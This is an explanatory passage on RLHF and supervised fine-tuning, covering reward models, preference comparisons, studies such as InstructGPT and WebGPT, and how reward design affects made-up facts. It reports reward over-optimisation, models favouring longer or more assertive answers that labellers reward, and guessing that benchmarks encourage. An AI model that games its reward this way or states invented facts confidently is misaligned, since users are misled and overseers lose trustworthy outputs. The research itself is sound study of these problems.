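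The score corrects the copying of poor demonstrations because it changes an answer's probability regardless of how many people would have written it. If careless answers score two points lower, the imitator that is careless 30% of the time becomes careless 5.5% of the time at $\beta = 1$. The score can also make the true answer the most likely one when most people get the question wrong, which a low temperature cannot do. If nine writers in ten repeat the superstition about the broken mirror and the true answer scores three points higher, the true answer's probability rises from 10% to 69%. This works only if the labellers know the truth and the reference model gives the true answer at least occasionally.

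Correcting fabrication requires both the learned reward and the model's own samples. A labeller can reject a wrong date in the model's answer, but only after looking up the right one. The reward model must then detect such errors in millions of unchecked answers, and since it began as a copy of the SFT model, it may be missing the same facts.

On-policy sampling is the main remedy for errors that build on one another, and scoring the whole answer also helps. This works only if the reward model can still accurately score the text that the language model produces late in training. The reward model learned from comparisons of earlier answers, which for InstructGPT came mostly from SFT models, and reinforcement learning changes the answers. The mismatch between training and use therefore moves from the language model to the reward model. The KL penalty keeps this mismatch small, and developers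 can collect fresh comparisons of the latest model's answers, which Lambert considers important for good results. If training continues too long against an old reward model, the scores rise while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

### Why can judging be easier than writing?

According to Lambert, one of the main intuitions behind preference data is that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. For example, a person looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 might have to try 23 primes before reaching 89, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication.

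Swamy and colleagues call this the generation-verification gap. They argue that it helps the reward model as well as the labeller, because a simple rule for judging answers takes fewer comparisons to learn than a complicated procedure for writing them. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the models that do well by that rule. They also point out that sampling from the model cannot create new information about what people want. All of that information comes from the comparisons, and a reward model trained on them can lose some of it but cannot add any.

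A labeller comparing two summaries has some advantages over a writer starting from a blank page, even for short summaries such as those of the beach post, where the gap looks small. The young man's own TL;DR left out that he had never been on a date, which is easy to miss until one reads it beside a summary that mentions it. The labeller also reacts to mistakes that no careful writer would make, such as "500" in place of "300". This is the most likely reason that one bit from a labeller can be more useful than its size suggests.

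Judging a response is sometimes as hard as writing one. A long report with forty dates may take as long to check as to write, and a labeller paid to work quickly will probably judge it on style and apparent confidence. Even on ordinary customer requests, InstructGPT's labellers disagreed about which response was better in about 27% of pairs.

### What a comparison cannot convey

A comparison shows only that the chosen answer was judged better than the alternative. Lambert notes that labellers pick an answer even when all the answers to a prompt are wrong. Algorithms that score each answer relative to the others have the same problem. If GRPO samples ten made-up dates and the reward model scores one slightly higher because it is carefully worded, that date gets a positive weight and becomes more likely. The model learns to abstain only if "I don't know" appears among the samples and scores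 higher than the made-up dates.

A comparison also leaves out how much better the chosen answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine one pair of answers that differ only by an obvious spelling mistake and another in which one answer gives dangerous medical advice. Labellers would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model infers strength of preference from how often people choose each answer, so it gives both pairs the same difference in score. The problem is usually worse in real datasets, because each pair has been compared only once and there is no frequency to observe.

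Comparisons can therefore teach a model which errors are more serious only when the errors occur in answers to the same prompt. A labeller who has to choose between a misspelt answer and a dangerous one shows which error matters more, but the data contain no such judgement about errors in answers to different prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that learns only which of two answers people prefer can always pick the best available model. In their example, one model corrects a medical error, which is worth 100 units to the developer, and another makes small improvements to two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. The proof depends on such trade-offs, because if one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, ranking the answers would be enough to identify it. But a model with limited capacity and a KL penalty cannot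 improve every answer at once. When the researchers tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO training run, the overall loss fell, but 27 of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Meta's Llama 2 addressed part of this by having annotators rate how much better the chosen answer was. According to Lambert, its reward model's loss was

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

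where the margin $m$ is larger for clearer preferences. This is the softmax margin with people supplying the costs. Whitfill and Slocum object that points on a rating scale are not real quantities, so five points need not be worth five times as much as one. They asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer instead, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. Each took only about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

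A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This is partly expected, since only the first model was trained on amounts. The researchers also report better results on benchmarks of human preference, which is stronger evidence that the amounts contain useful information. However, the payments were hypothetical, so people may have chosen the amounts carelessly.

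The Bradley-Terry model can also fail to fit preferences pooled from different people. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each labeller had a clear favourite. Swamy and colleagues accept that the model does not reasonably describe choices pooled from many raters, and any large project has to use such pooled choices.

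## Do people prefer models trained on feedback to models trained on demonstrations?

In the experiments that made RLHF popular, labellers chose the output of models with a learned reward more often than that of their SFT counterparts. OpenAI researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022, on summaries, web research and customers' requests. But the models with a reward also took more human work, because they used comparisons as well as demonstrations. The experiments don't show whether the same work would have achieved as much if people had spent it on writing more or better demonstrations.

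### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred each model's summary to the original poster's TL;DR. Labellers preferred the summaries of their SFT model with about 13 billion parameters 43% of the time. The figure was 61% for an RLHF model a tenth of that size, and about 70% for one with 6.7 billion parameters.

Disagreement between labellers moves all such figures towards 50%. In this evaluation, two labellers who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and labellers made mistakes independently, each would pick the better summary about 84% of the time, so a model whose summaries were always better would win only about 84% of its comparisons.

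Length is a more serious complication, because the RLHF models had learned to write the longer summaries that labellers tend to prefer. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices. It is essentially the Bradley-Terry model with one score per language model and an extra term for length:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + c \ln \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

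Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two models, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ measures how much labellers favour longer summaries. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, leaving only the difference between the models' scores. With this correction, the RLHF models' win rates against the human summaries fell by about five percentage points, to about 65% for the larger model. Length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. The RLHF model also beat the SFT model on summaries of similar length.

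Labellers separately rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The RLHF models did better than the SFT models on all four. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the human summaries. Coverage improved most, and it is also where extra length helps most. Accuracy improved less, which is slightly awkward for the 2020 argument, because its main example of an important error was making up facts.

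The SFT models may have been weaker than necessary. Stiennon and colleagues trained them for one epoch, whereas Ouyang and colleagues got better results with 16. But Ouyang's team had only about a ninth as many demonstrations, so extra epochs might have helped Stiennon's models less. Stiennon and colleagues also report that they trained the SFT models with less precise arithmetic than the RLHF models and forgot to correct this before the human evaluations. They estimate that correcting it would have helped less than making the model 20% larger, which is too little to explain why an SFT model lost to an RLHF model a tenth its size.

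### From Reddit to the news

The researchers also tried the Reddit models on news articles without further training. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. All the models in this table have 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained model with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
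| RLHF on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |

The RLHF model performed nearly as well as the model trained on news summaries, although it had never trained on any and its own summaries were little more than half as long. The SFT model trained on Reddit did slightly worse than a model with no fine-tuning, but among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the SFT model did better.

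Some of the RLHF model's lead over the Reddit SFT model is again due to length, as its summaries were 48 characters longer. Each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.38 points higher among the SFT model's summaries and 0.87 points higher among the RLHF model's. Length may therefore account for between 0.18 and 0.42 points of the 0.84-point lead, leaving at least half of it unexplained. One plausible reason for the rest is that imitation teaches a model how Reddit users write, which is of little use for news, while labellers' choices depend on what makes a summary good more generally.

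### Answers researched on the web

Contractors wrote WebGPT's demonstrations specifically to train the model, which avoided the problem of hasty Reddit demonstrations. They answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using a simple text browser with nearly the same commands as the model's, and had to support their answers with quotations from web pages. Nakano and colleagues gave the demonstrators and the labellers very similar criteria for a good answer.

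They used the reward model both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-64, in which the imitation model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Labellers compared answers from the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, and a tie counted as half a win:

| Answers from | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | The demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | The imitation model | 68% |
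| Reinforcement learning | The imitation model | 58% |

Labellers also preferred the best-of-64 answers to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. For that test, the researchers removed the model's citations, hired new labellers and gave them much shorter instructions.

The 56% is the most striking result, since these demonstrators were trained, paid and working to the same standard. But best-of-64 had 64 attempts at each question, while the demonstrator and the imitation model had one. The 58% is the fairest measure of how much the reward improved the model itself, because each model wrote one answer. That lead is modest, and it would have looked much larger if Nakano and colleagues had not first tuned the imitation model.

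The paper also gives enough detail to estimate roughly how many demonstrations contractors could have written in the time they spent on comparisons. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so the 6,209 demonstrations took about 1,550 hours, and the roughly 16,000 comparisons used to train the final reward models took about 2,670 hours. In those 2,670 hours, contractors could have written about 10,700 more demonstrations, bringing the total to 2.7 times the original number.

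Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13 points, as measured by a reward model kept for evaluation. If that trend had continued, the extra demonstrations would have added about 0.19 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.19-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 55% against the original imitation model. On this estimate, collecting comparisons was a slightly better use of people's time if the model writes one answer, and a much better use if it can write 64. The estimate extrapolates beyond the data and uses a reward model instead of human judges, so the difference between 55% and 58% is only weak evidence.

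### Customers' requests

InstructGPT extended the test from single tasks to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, such as brainstorming, rewriting and fiction. Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-3: the pretrained model, the same model with a prompt that showed it how to follow instructions, an SFT model and the full RLHF model. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the prompt that led to the highest reward model scores.

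Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, to those of prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, and to those of the SFT model 73% of the time. The SFT model did better than prompted GPT-3 when the researchers compared every model with the SFT model. The similar win rates of 71% and 73% are consistent with this, given margins of error of two to four points. Labellers also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

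Ouyang and colleagues partly answered nostalgebraist's objection that people naturally prefer a model trained on what they like. They hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Both groups came from the same suppliers, however, so they may have had similar tastes. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on requests that customers had written for GPT-3 rather than for an earlier InstructGPT model.

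The comparison between RLHF and SFT has a different weakness, which is visible in where the training prompts came from:

| Training stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

The main test used requests from other customers. Customers wrote 11% of the prompts for SFT, 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The RLHF model was therefore trained far more than the SFT model on the kind of request used in the test. The 11,295 labeller-written prompts also cover fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks, because the team made several prompts from a single instruction by attaching different worked examples. Demonstrations for these prompts averaged 38 tokens, compared with 88 for customers' prompts.

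Another result in the same paper suggests that this mismatch matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. InstructGPT beat the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, and both also did worse than the SFT model, which had learned from only 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers attribute this mainly to public collections favouring tasks that are easy to mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. If the choice of tasks can outweigh a nearly eightyfold difference in the number of examples, it may also explain some of InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model. The experiment cannot show how much, because the researchers did not train an SFT model on demonstrations for the 26,584 customer prompts.

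Doing so would have taken a lot of labour, whereas RLHF needed fairly little extra computation. Training the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model took about 12 times as much computation as training the SFT model, but less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, and the labelling took thousands of hours.

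### Which tasks gain from comparisons?

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, compared the two methods using the same pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers trained one model to imitate the better answers and another, a reward model, on the pairs. They then tested how well each picked out the better answer in new cases, ranking answers by the reward model's score or by the imitation model's average log probability per token. They repeated this for models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

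The reward models were clearly better than the imitation models on three datasets in which quality is a matter of degree, and their advantage tended to grow with model size. One dataset was Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries. The other two tested whether models could identify the most sensible continuation of a story and the more pleasant of two situations. On six datasets with right and wrong answers, the two methods performed about equally well. For example, when the researchers generated 100 versions of each of many Python functions, the version ranked highest by the imitation model passed its tests about as often as the one ranked highest by the reward model.

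Askell and colleagues find this fairly intuitive. When quality is a matter of degree, a developer training by imitation must choose between using only the few best examples and using a larger number of decent ones. By contrast, all functions that pass their tests are equally good examples. The imitation models were also unusually good at programming because they had already been trained on a lot of Python code.

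This experiment mainly tested how well the models judge answers, not how well they write them. As with the earlier tests of likelihood, the imitation model was at a disadvantage because it never saw the worse answers. The division into two types of task is also partly a matter of opinion. The dataset of story continuations marks one option as correct, but Askell and colleagues classed it as a task where quality varies by degree because the other options are only less sensible. Still, the pattern suggests that OpenAI's three studies used tasks that favour training on feedback. The quality of summaries, explanations and creative writing varies by degree, and a developer should not expect an equally large gain on tasks with a single right answer.

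### Demonstrations and comparisons from the same people

Because of the cost, Stiennon and colleagues never tested RLHF against SFT on equally expensive demonstrations. A closely related OpenAI team ran such a test a year later in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels by first condensing short passages and then condensing the resulting summaries. The same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons.

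To save labour, the researchers ran the test on single passages, with a model of 6 billion parameters. They trained SFT models on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then trained the first two further with one round of reinforcement learning, using about as many comparisons for each model as it had had demonstrations.

With 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, the RLHF model was about as good as the SFT model with 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it was significantly better than the SFT model with 20,000 demonstrations. Demonstrations had diminishing returns, so after the first 10,000, another comparison was worth much more than another demonstration.

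Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect as demonstrations, so 5,000 of each took as much time as about 6,700 demonstrations. RLHF therefore matched the SFT model with a third less human work. In the larger test, RLHF produced a better model, again with a third less work.

This is the best evidence that the advantage of RLHF does not come only from better data, since the same trained people provided both the demonstrations and the comparisons. It also supports a narrower claim than the one people often draw from the 2020 paper. Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons are more efficient once the model has passed a certain level of quality, which it reached through demonstrations. The test covered only one task and one model size. Passages from novels also suit comparisons well, because a labeller has to read the passage either way, and choosing between two summaries is less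 work than writing one.

For each of 40 popular books published in 2020, Wu and colleagues paid two labellers to read the book, write a summary and rate the other summaries. At 175 billion parameters, RLHF models clearly outperformed the SFT model, though they had also been trained on much more human data. Both kinds of model were rated far below the labellers. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15% scored 5. A similar method had beaten human summaries on Reddit, but those were written hastily, whereas the labellers here were paid and had read the whole book.

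### Later comparisons at equal cost

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to divide a fixed data budget between demonstrations and comparisons. They fine-tuned more than a thousand models on between 100 and 20,000 examples, varying the share of demonstrations from all to none and using the rest of the budget for comparisons. Their main method for learning from comparisons was DPO. They tested summarisation, general helpfulness, following precise instructions and primary-school mathematics, mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

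With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more, mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons did best, and the optimal share of comparisons grew with the number of examples. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. Wu and colleagues also found that comparisons become worthwhile after a certain point, but that point came much earlier here.

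Training without demonstrations gave worse results, especially in mathematics. The pretrained model often gave an answer without working, and comparisons alone did not reliably teach it to reason step by step in the required format. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before training on comparisons improved results on mathematical benchmarks by 15–20%. Even the best mixture of demonstrations and comparisons was only modestly better than SFT alone at mathematics, which is consistent with what Askell and colleagues found for tasks with right and wrong answers.

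Counting examples treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive, so Raghavendra and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with different prices. In most cases, it was still best to spend most of the money on comparisons after some initial SFT. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they cost much less than comparisons. The actual ratio varies with the task:

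| Task | One demonstration | One comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question with web research | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Nakano and colleagues |
| Summarising a passage of a novel | Three times as long | | Wu and colleagues |
| Human annotation, from published estimates | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Mathematics, annotated by GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |

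Comparing answers was only slightly quicker than writing demonstrations for WebGPT, because a labeller had to read two long answers and check whether their sources supported them. Judging was easier than writing in these cases, but the speedup ranged from a factor of three to almost nothing.

The 2025 study does not settle whether people prefer the results, because GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers. The demonstrations for summarisation were TL;DRs from Reddit, so that part of the study repeats the main weakness of the 2020 experiment. The results for mathematics and precise instructions are more reliable in these respects, because the researchers used the same kind of source for the demonstrations and the feedback, and scored the answers automatically.

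By 2026, the larger difference in cost was between human and machine judgements. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30, while a machine comparison, in which one model writes two answers and another chooses between them, costs one or two cents. They spent equal sums on human and machine comparisons and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first by SFT on the preferred answers and then by DPO on the pairs.

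Synthetic comparisons did at least as well as human ones at every budget where both were tested, up to $1,000. Most of the improvement from synthetic comparisons came within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off. On helpfulness, human comparisons overtook synthetic ones for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. Human comparisons never overtook synthetic ones on summarisation, where Llama 3.1 8B's best win rate against reference summaries was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data.

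Training on a small number of human comparisons could even make a model worse. Without any fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. After training on 230 human comparisons, which would cost about $300, they won only 20% of the time. It took about 6,000 comparisons to return to the original win rate.

These results probably exaggerate the weakness of human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues had collected the human comparisons of summaries, so most of the answers in them came from OpenAI's models of 2020 or from Reddit users. The synthetic answers came from a much newer model. Training began with SFT on the preferred answers, so better answers would have helped even if the choices between them had been no better. A language model also judged the final contests, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the model that labelled the synthetic data.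 The researchers checked the judge on 50 contests per task, and it agreed with two of the paper's authors 66–78% of the time. The two authors agreed with each other on 80% of the helpful answers but only 60% of the summaries.

Banerjee and colleagues trained every fine-tuned model with both SFT and comparisons, so their study compares sources of feedback but does not compare feedback with demonstrations. Neither their study nor the 2025 study repeats the 2021 test, in which the same trained people supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, and people judged the results.

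## Does optimising a reward reduce made-up facts?

InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3, but the SFT model did so even less often. Ouyang and colleagues measured this on customers' closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, where an answer should contain only information from the text. Labellers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. OpenAI's announcement of the models also included a figure for SFT, and some readers concluded from it that RLHF makes fabrication worse. The announcement's figures combine models of different sizes, and its figure for InstructGPT is slightly lower than the paper's.

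| Model | Made-up information, closed-domain tasks | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 41.3% |

The table compares InstructGPT with an SFT model other than the one its reinforcement learning started from. The SFT model in the table trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, whereas the starting model trained for two, with some pretraining text mixed in. The reward model's training data also contained few closed-domain tasks. Summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a text made up less than 9% of the customers' prompts in that data. When the goals conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model may therefore have learned a laxer standard than the one labellers used to judge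 the results.

The argument that imitation teaches a model to make up facts it never learned also doesn't apply to closed-domain tasks. Good demonstrations of these tasks show the model how to keep to the supplied text, so it isn't surprising that SFT did well. But the SFT model did no better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions.

The TruthfulQA results also depend heavily on the prompt. In one test, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. In another, they gave the same instruction along with six example questions and answers. Specially trained models graded the answers of the 175-billion-parameter models:

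| Model | True and informative, instruction only | False, instruction only | True and informative, with examples | False, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 22.6% | 43.0% | 24.2% | 56.2% |
| SFT | 25.7% | 33.5% | 20.6% | 14.8% |
| InstructGPT | 49.4% | 18.5% | 31.5% | 39.0% |

With the instruction alone, InstructGPT gave the fewest false answers and the most answers that were both true and informative. With the examples added, the SFT model gave far fewer false answers than InstructGPT, but about 65% of its answers were true but uninformative, a category that includes "I have no comment". A model can avoid false answers this way without being any better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

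The problem extends beyond InstructGPT. Lin, Gao and colleagues observed that the conventional sequence of SFT and then reinforcement learning often leads models to state more false facts, and they identified causes in both stages.

### When a made-up answer scores as well as a true one

The formula for the optimal model explains how a reward can increase fabrication. In the earlier example with three answers, the made-up date almost disappeared because the reward model scored it −2. Suppose instead that the reward model cannot tell it from the correct date and gives both a score of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum is:

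| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct date | 0.50 | 1 | 0.572 |
| A made-up date | 0.30 | 1 | 0.343 |
| "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.084 |

The model gives both dates more often and says "I don't know" less often. When it gives a date, it is still right 62.5% of the time. With a weaker KL penalty, it almost never says "I don't know", and made-up dates approach 37.5% of its responses.

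Training can make fabrication more common even when the reward model detects some fabrications. In this example, the made-up date becomes rarer only if its score is below 0.80, which is more than 0.20 points below the correct date's score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.20 means that labellers choose the correct date over the made-up one 55% of the time. If they choose it less often than that, and the correct date still scores one point higher than "I don't know", training makes the made-up date more common.

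It therefore matters how well people notice false statements. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions from 1 to 5. A different group marked specific errors in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other kind of error, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably score "I don't know" below a plausible made-up answer.

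In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously, as if they didn't know the subject, or authoritatively, as if they were experts. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset of the texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of texts in which they found errors were:

| Style | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
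|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers, although they were instructed to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. The assertive texts contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers missed about nine in ten of those errors. They also tended to rate more assertive texts higher for quality (correlation 0.68).

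The researchers' own checks covered only 300 texts for each type of error and may have been somewhat biased. OpenAI also screened and trained its labellers, and Hosking and colleagues think trained labellers would reduce the problem. They found some evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

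### When is it worth guessing?

A reward based on checked facts isn't misled by a confident tone, but the developer still has to decide what "I don't know" is worth. Write $R_c$ for the reward for a correct answer, $R_w$ for a wrong one and $R_a$ for abstaining. If the model's best answer is correct with probability $p$, answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p R_c + (1-p) R_w > R_a, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}$$

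If the reward is +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 60% likely to be right. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model knew 60 answers and had a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others. The table shows the total reward it can expect from three strategies:

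| Reward: correct / wrong / abstain | Guesses the other 40 | Abstains on the other 40 | Abstains on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 64 | 60 | 0 |
| +2 / −3 / −3 | 20 | 0 | −300 |
| +2 / −3 / 0 | 20 | 120 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 / 1 | 64 | 100 | 100 |

A penalty for wrong answers does not discourage guessing if abstaining carries the same penalty, as in the second row. In the last row, abstaining earns full marks, so a model that declines every question scores as well as one that answers the 60 it can get right and declines the rest.

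### Learning what to do with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested two of these rewards and compared the results with SFT. They started from the idea that a model struggles to learn a separate answer to each training question about something unfamiliar. It can still reduce its loss by learning a single distribution of responses that works best across all of those questions:

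$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss and $s_i$ is the feedback for question $i$, which is a target answer in SFT and a reward function in reinforcement learning. $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the same for every question, so the researchers call it an intelligent "blind guess". They predicted that a model would default to this guess on new unfamiliar questions.

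The SFT experiments fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on questions from a trivia dataset. A question counted as more unfamiliar the more wrong answers the pretrained model gave in 12 samples. The training set had three versions. The first gave the correct answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The third used "I don't know" as often as the second, but for questions chosen at random.

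As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on correct answers gave more wrong answers, and the model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said it more often. The model trained to say "I don't know" to randomly chosen questions said it about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

A multiple-choice test confirmed that, when a question is unfamiliar, models fall back on the answers they saw for unfamiliar questions in training. When the correct options for unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached an even split over all four letters. When those options were always B or C, the predictions approached an even split between B and C.

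The reinforcement learning experiments used PPO with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining was −3 for some models and 0 for others. Both kinds of model favoured the correct answer when the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, the models that lost 3 points for abstaining guessed more, while the others abstained more.

SFT and reinforcement learning can both teach a model to abstain when it lacks the answer, but SFT needs somebody to relabel the training questions first. With reinforcement learning, a developer only needs to know the correct answers and choose the rewards, because the model's own attempts show where it tends to be wrong. The rewards must be chosen well, though, since changing only the reward for abstaining turned abstentions into guesses.

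### When the reward model lacks the facts too

Relabelling is much harder for long answers. If the model has learned some facts about an obscure person, a good demonstration biography would include those and leave out the rest, rather than being just "I don't know". Kang and colleagues note that such custom demonstrations can be expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning can use the model's own biographies instead, but it needs a reward model to score their accuracy, and the reward model may not have learned the relevant facts either.

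They found that reward models also make a blind guess when they cannot check an answer. They trained some reward models on data in which all the unfamiliar answers were correct, and others on data in which all of them were wrong. The first group increasingly rated new answers they could not check as correct, and the second increasingly rated them as wrong.

This matters when the training data come from a more knowledgeable model. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model for biographies and plot summaries on answers from GPT-3.5, and another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. An automated tool, FActScore, split each answer into claims and checked them against retrieved documents. Each answer's training label was 2 points for every true claim minus 3 for every false one.

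GPT-3.5 can state true facts that Llama 2 has never learned, so a reward model based on Llama 2 and trained on GPT-3.5's claims may learn to give high scores to claims about unfamiliar subjects. A well-informed demonstrator creates the same mismatch in SFT. Llama 2's own claims about unfamiliar subjects are more often false, so a reward model trained on them learns to give such claims low scores. The researchers call this a conservative reward model. They considered overly high scores more harmful than overly low ones, because reinforcement learning on overly high scores trains the model to make more false statements.

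The results agreed with this reasoning. The table gives the average share of each model's stated facts that were true:

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reinforcement learning models produced about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the SFT model made up a small yellow dog that lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets. The short films were still an error, but much less of the answer was made up.

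The comparison with SFT is not quite fair. The SFT model learned from reference texts with no information about which facts it knew, whereas the reward models learned from FActScore labels. FActScore also graded the final answers, so any consistent mistakes in its grading could favour the models trained on its labels. The comparison between the two reward models is better controlled, because only the source of their training answers differed.

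InstructGPT's reward model had one advantage by this standard, since it was trained mostly on comparisons of answers from OpenAI's own SFT models. But the same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of every InstructGPT model, including the one with 175 billion parameters. The larger model probably stored many facts that the reward model didn't, so the reward model would have had to score claims about those facts without being able to check them.

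### Benchmarks that reward a guess

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that this kind of guessing persists through later training because developers compete on benchmarks that reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, as in the first row of the table of rewards.

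With a threshold of zero, abstaining is never the best choice. A model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher on these benchmarks than an otherwise identical model that always admits when it is unsure, even though the guessing model makes up more answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

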